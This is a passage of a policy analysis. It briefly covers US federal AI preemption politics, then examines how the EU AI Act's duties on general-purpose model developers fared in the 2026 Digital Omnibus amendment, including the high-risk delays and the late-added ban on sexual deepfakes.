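Preemption also faced unusually strong opposition because governors and attorneys general of both parties wanted to keep their powers. A modest federal incident-reporting duty that left state laws alone wouldn't threaten those powers, so it might be easier to attach to a larger bill. But its main supporters would be safety groups, whereas preemption failed even with White House support.

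Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, following the November 2026 elections. Opponents of preemption therefore had little reason to accept it in December, while its backers had a strong reason to get it into the year-end package before they lost control of the agenda. Supporters of frontier duties could expect friendlier committee chairs, although some incoming leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdiction.

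The new majorities won't be large enough to pass contested AI duties on Democratic votes alone. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted. A frontier AI duty could therefore have majority support in both chambers in 2027 and still have to be attached to a spending or defence bill to get past the president.

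## The EU AI Act: a combined statute and its first amendment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, combined three kinds of rules in one law. It includes popular bans on a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, education and policing or built into products such as medical devices. It also places duties on the developers of *general-purpose models*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The act's first amendment, in July 2026, treated these parts very differently.

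### How the model duties got into the act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the text. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned some uses of AI and set rules for high-risk systems, but it included no duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added those duties over the next two years, as ChatGPT made such models famous.

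In November 2023, with the talks nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the act should regulate uses of AI and leave model developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They were worried partly about European start-ups such as France's Mistral. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the two sides compromised in December. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them, but the heaviest duties apply only to models with *systemic risk*, which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

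Putting the duties in the same act as the other rules may have helped them survive. The three governments represented nearly half of the EU's population, so they could have blocked the act in the Council if a fourth had joined them. But that would also have blocked the bans and the high-risk rules, six months before a European election. Still, the compromise had narrowed the duties, and the three governments might have accepted the narrower version in a separate law. Parliament passed the whole act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

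### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, five days before the second anniversary of the AI Act's entry into force.

| Part of the AI Act | What the amendment did |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | Added two bans, on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
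| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Delayed the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed the rules by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, and moved machinery to separate rules |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market four more months |
| AI training for companies' staff | Weakened the duty |
| Duties on general-purpose models | No change |
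| Enforcement by the AI Office | Expanded |

The delay will exempt some high-risk systems for good. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that companies would have an incentive to release their riskiest systems before the deadline.

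Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas' history of each change, explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission also wanted to remove companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but Parliament kept a milder version. Companies must still register systems they have judged not to be high-risk despite their use in a high-risk area, though they can disclose less about them, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

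Machinery makers no longer have to follow most of the AI Act directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, it can waive AI Act requirements where product-safety law already gives the same protection. The high-risk rules could therefore shrink further without another vote on the act itself.

The AI Office, a body within the Commission, gained sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines.

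The amendment did not change articles 51 to 55, which define systemic risk and set out the duties of model developers. The only change to that chapter concerns the codes of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission must now assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, but it can no longer formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. This change is minor because the codes are voluntary. The amendment also strengthened the office that enforces the developers' duties, which are the EU's equivalent of a frontier duty.

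### How the ban on sexual deepfakes got in

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new bans. In late December, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and people used it to undress women and girls in photographs. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by the nonprofit AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images over 5 and 6 January alone. Fifty-seven members of Parliament pushed for an explicit ban. The Commission later confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems that can make such images.

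In the Council, Spain proposed adding a ban to the omnibus. The Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a working paper from early March, records how other governments responded. Ireland and Slovenia supported the idea but wanted careful drafting. Belgium agreed with the proposal's aim but said it must not slow the bill down. Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay a law that companies needed before August.

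These governments were worried about time because the high-risk rules would start on 2 August 2026 unless the omnibus passed first. That deadline made the omnibus an excellent bill to attach the ban to. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block it unless it included the ban, according to *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 10 March 2026). A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four governments that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these four represent about 46 percent. The Council added the ban at the last minute.

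The threat wasn't entirely believable, since Germany badly wanted relief for its industry and would have lost it by blocking the bill. But the other governments had little reason to test it. Their recorded objections were mostly about timing, drafting and overlap with other laws, so they gave up little by accepting the ban.

The ban was therefore a late addition to a bill about delays, and its supporters used the urgency of the delays to get it passed. It became law less than seven months after the Grok scandal, whereas the original AI Act took more than three years. A separate bill would have had to wait for a Commission proposal, and the Commission was already months late with its review of which AI practices to prohibit.

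The ban covers apps made for undressing people, and it also prohibits companies from selling other systems without reasonable safeguards if those systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. General image generators therefore need protections such as filters or training to refuse these requests. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### Whether the ban helped the delays pass

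Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the votes of each political group.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
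| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The Greens and the Left are the groups most likely to have accepted the delays to get the ban. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that both groups welcomed the ban but said there had been no need to reopen the AI Act. Most Greens then voted for the bill, while most of the Left voted against it. The bill would still have passed, 380 to 100, if all 43 members of the two groups who voted for it had voted against it.

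If the Socialists who voted yes had switched as well, the bill would still have passed, but only by 266 to 214. A united left might have found allies on the right, since a motion by the far-right Patriots to stop the deal had attracted 135 votes. But the right-wing groups mostly complained that the bill didn't simplify enough, and if it had been in real danger, many abstainers would have had good reason to vote for it to secure the delays.

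An earlier vote also suggests that members were responding mainly to the rules for industry. In March, Parliament had adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Both the March and June versions contained the ban, but the March version would have moved all twelve sectors of regulated products out of the AI Act's main requirements, while the June version did so only for machinery. Support fell by 146 votes and abstentions rose by 151, so the ban evidently wasn't enough to keep those members' support once the bill offered industry less.

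French votes show that support for the ban was only weakly linked to support for the bill. The French government had threatened to block the omnibus unless it included the ban, but only seven French members voted for the final text, while 57 abstained.

The ban had more influence on the bargaining before the vote. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) argues that the left, a minority in this Parliament, used its political capital on the ban and let the right pursue its exemptions for industry. The left was counting on the Commission and the national governments to resist those exemptions. This plan nearly failed when Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, took up industry's case and won over France and Italy.

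Talks broke down in late April over the exemptions. The Greens had come ready to agree on the ban. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, Greens/EFA accused the centre-right of putting companies ahead of women and children. That is a partisan account, but the centre-right did risk both the ban and the August deadline to get more for industry. Including a popular ban didn't make its negotiators back down. On 7 May they settled for an exemption covering only machinery.

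The ban didn't win over the delay's critics outside Parliament either. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil society group ECNL, opposed the delay and complained that the Commission had skipped a proper impact assessment and public consultation. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, called on legislators to reject the final deal even though it included the ban. Businesses didn't get everything they wanted either. *Omnibus agreement*, by the law firm Linklaters, welcomed the delay and the changes for machinery but called the simplifications modest.

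The delays would probably have passed without the ban. Most of Parliament and the Council wanted them, and if the bill had failed, the high-risk rules would have taken effect before companies had the standards they needed to comply. Adding the ban helped most clearly in the Council, where it ended the threat from four governments, but they had made that threat only to get the ban.

### Why the parts fared differently

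The amendment's official reasons for delaying the high-risk rules have little to do with the AI Act being a combined statute. Technical standards were late, many countries hadn't set up their enforcement bodies, and compliance was proving more expensive than expected. A separate law on high-risk AI would have had the same problems. Critics doubt these were the only reasons, and Reuters (2026) reported their view that Europe had given in to large technology companies. But those companies would have lobbied over a separate law too.

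The delays were also part of a much wider campaign to cut regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission had put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. The Commission was rewriting laws that had nothing to do with AI, so the AI Act can't have become a target because it combined several kinds of AI rule.

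The duties on model developers were in a better position. They had applied since August 2025, and developers already had a code of practice for complying, so nobody could argue that guidance was missing. The duties also affected far fewer companies, many of them American, while the high-risk rules affected manufacturers across Europe that could appeal to their own governments. Connecticut's business groups likewise objected much more to the hiring rules in SB 5 than to its frontier section. In a broad AI bill, a frontier duty may attract less opposition than the rules around it.

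Being in a combined law still exposed the model duties to some risk. Once the Commission had proposed amending the act, Parliament and the Council could add a ban that nobody had planned and exempt machinery from most of the rules, and they could have weakened the model duties in the same bill. They could have changed a separate law on models only if the Commission had proposed amending that law.

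The new ban may also link the two halves of the act, though the link is too new to have been tested. For a product such as Grok, the AI Office now enforces both the ban on sexual deepfakes and the duties on the underlying model. A government that weakened the office to help model developers would also weaken enforcement of a very popular ban.

The model duties survived this first amendment, but that is weak evidence that they will last. The Commission couldn't fine developers for breaching them until August 2026, after the amendment had passed, so developers had less reason to oppose the duties than they will once fines are possible. The high-risk rules could be delayed again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

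The EU's procedures also limit the comparison with American legislatures. No president or governor can veto an EU law, and only the Commission can propose one, so a sponsor in Parliament can't introduce a duty on her own or bring it back the following year. Negotiators settle most of the text in private, so it is hard to tell whether anyone offered to leave the model duties alone in return for something else.
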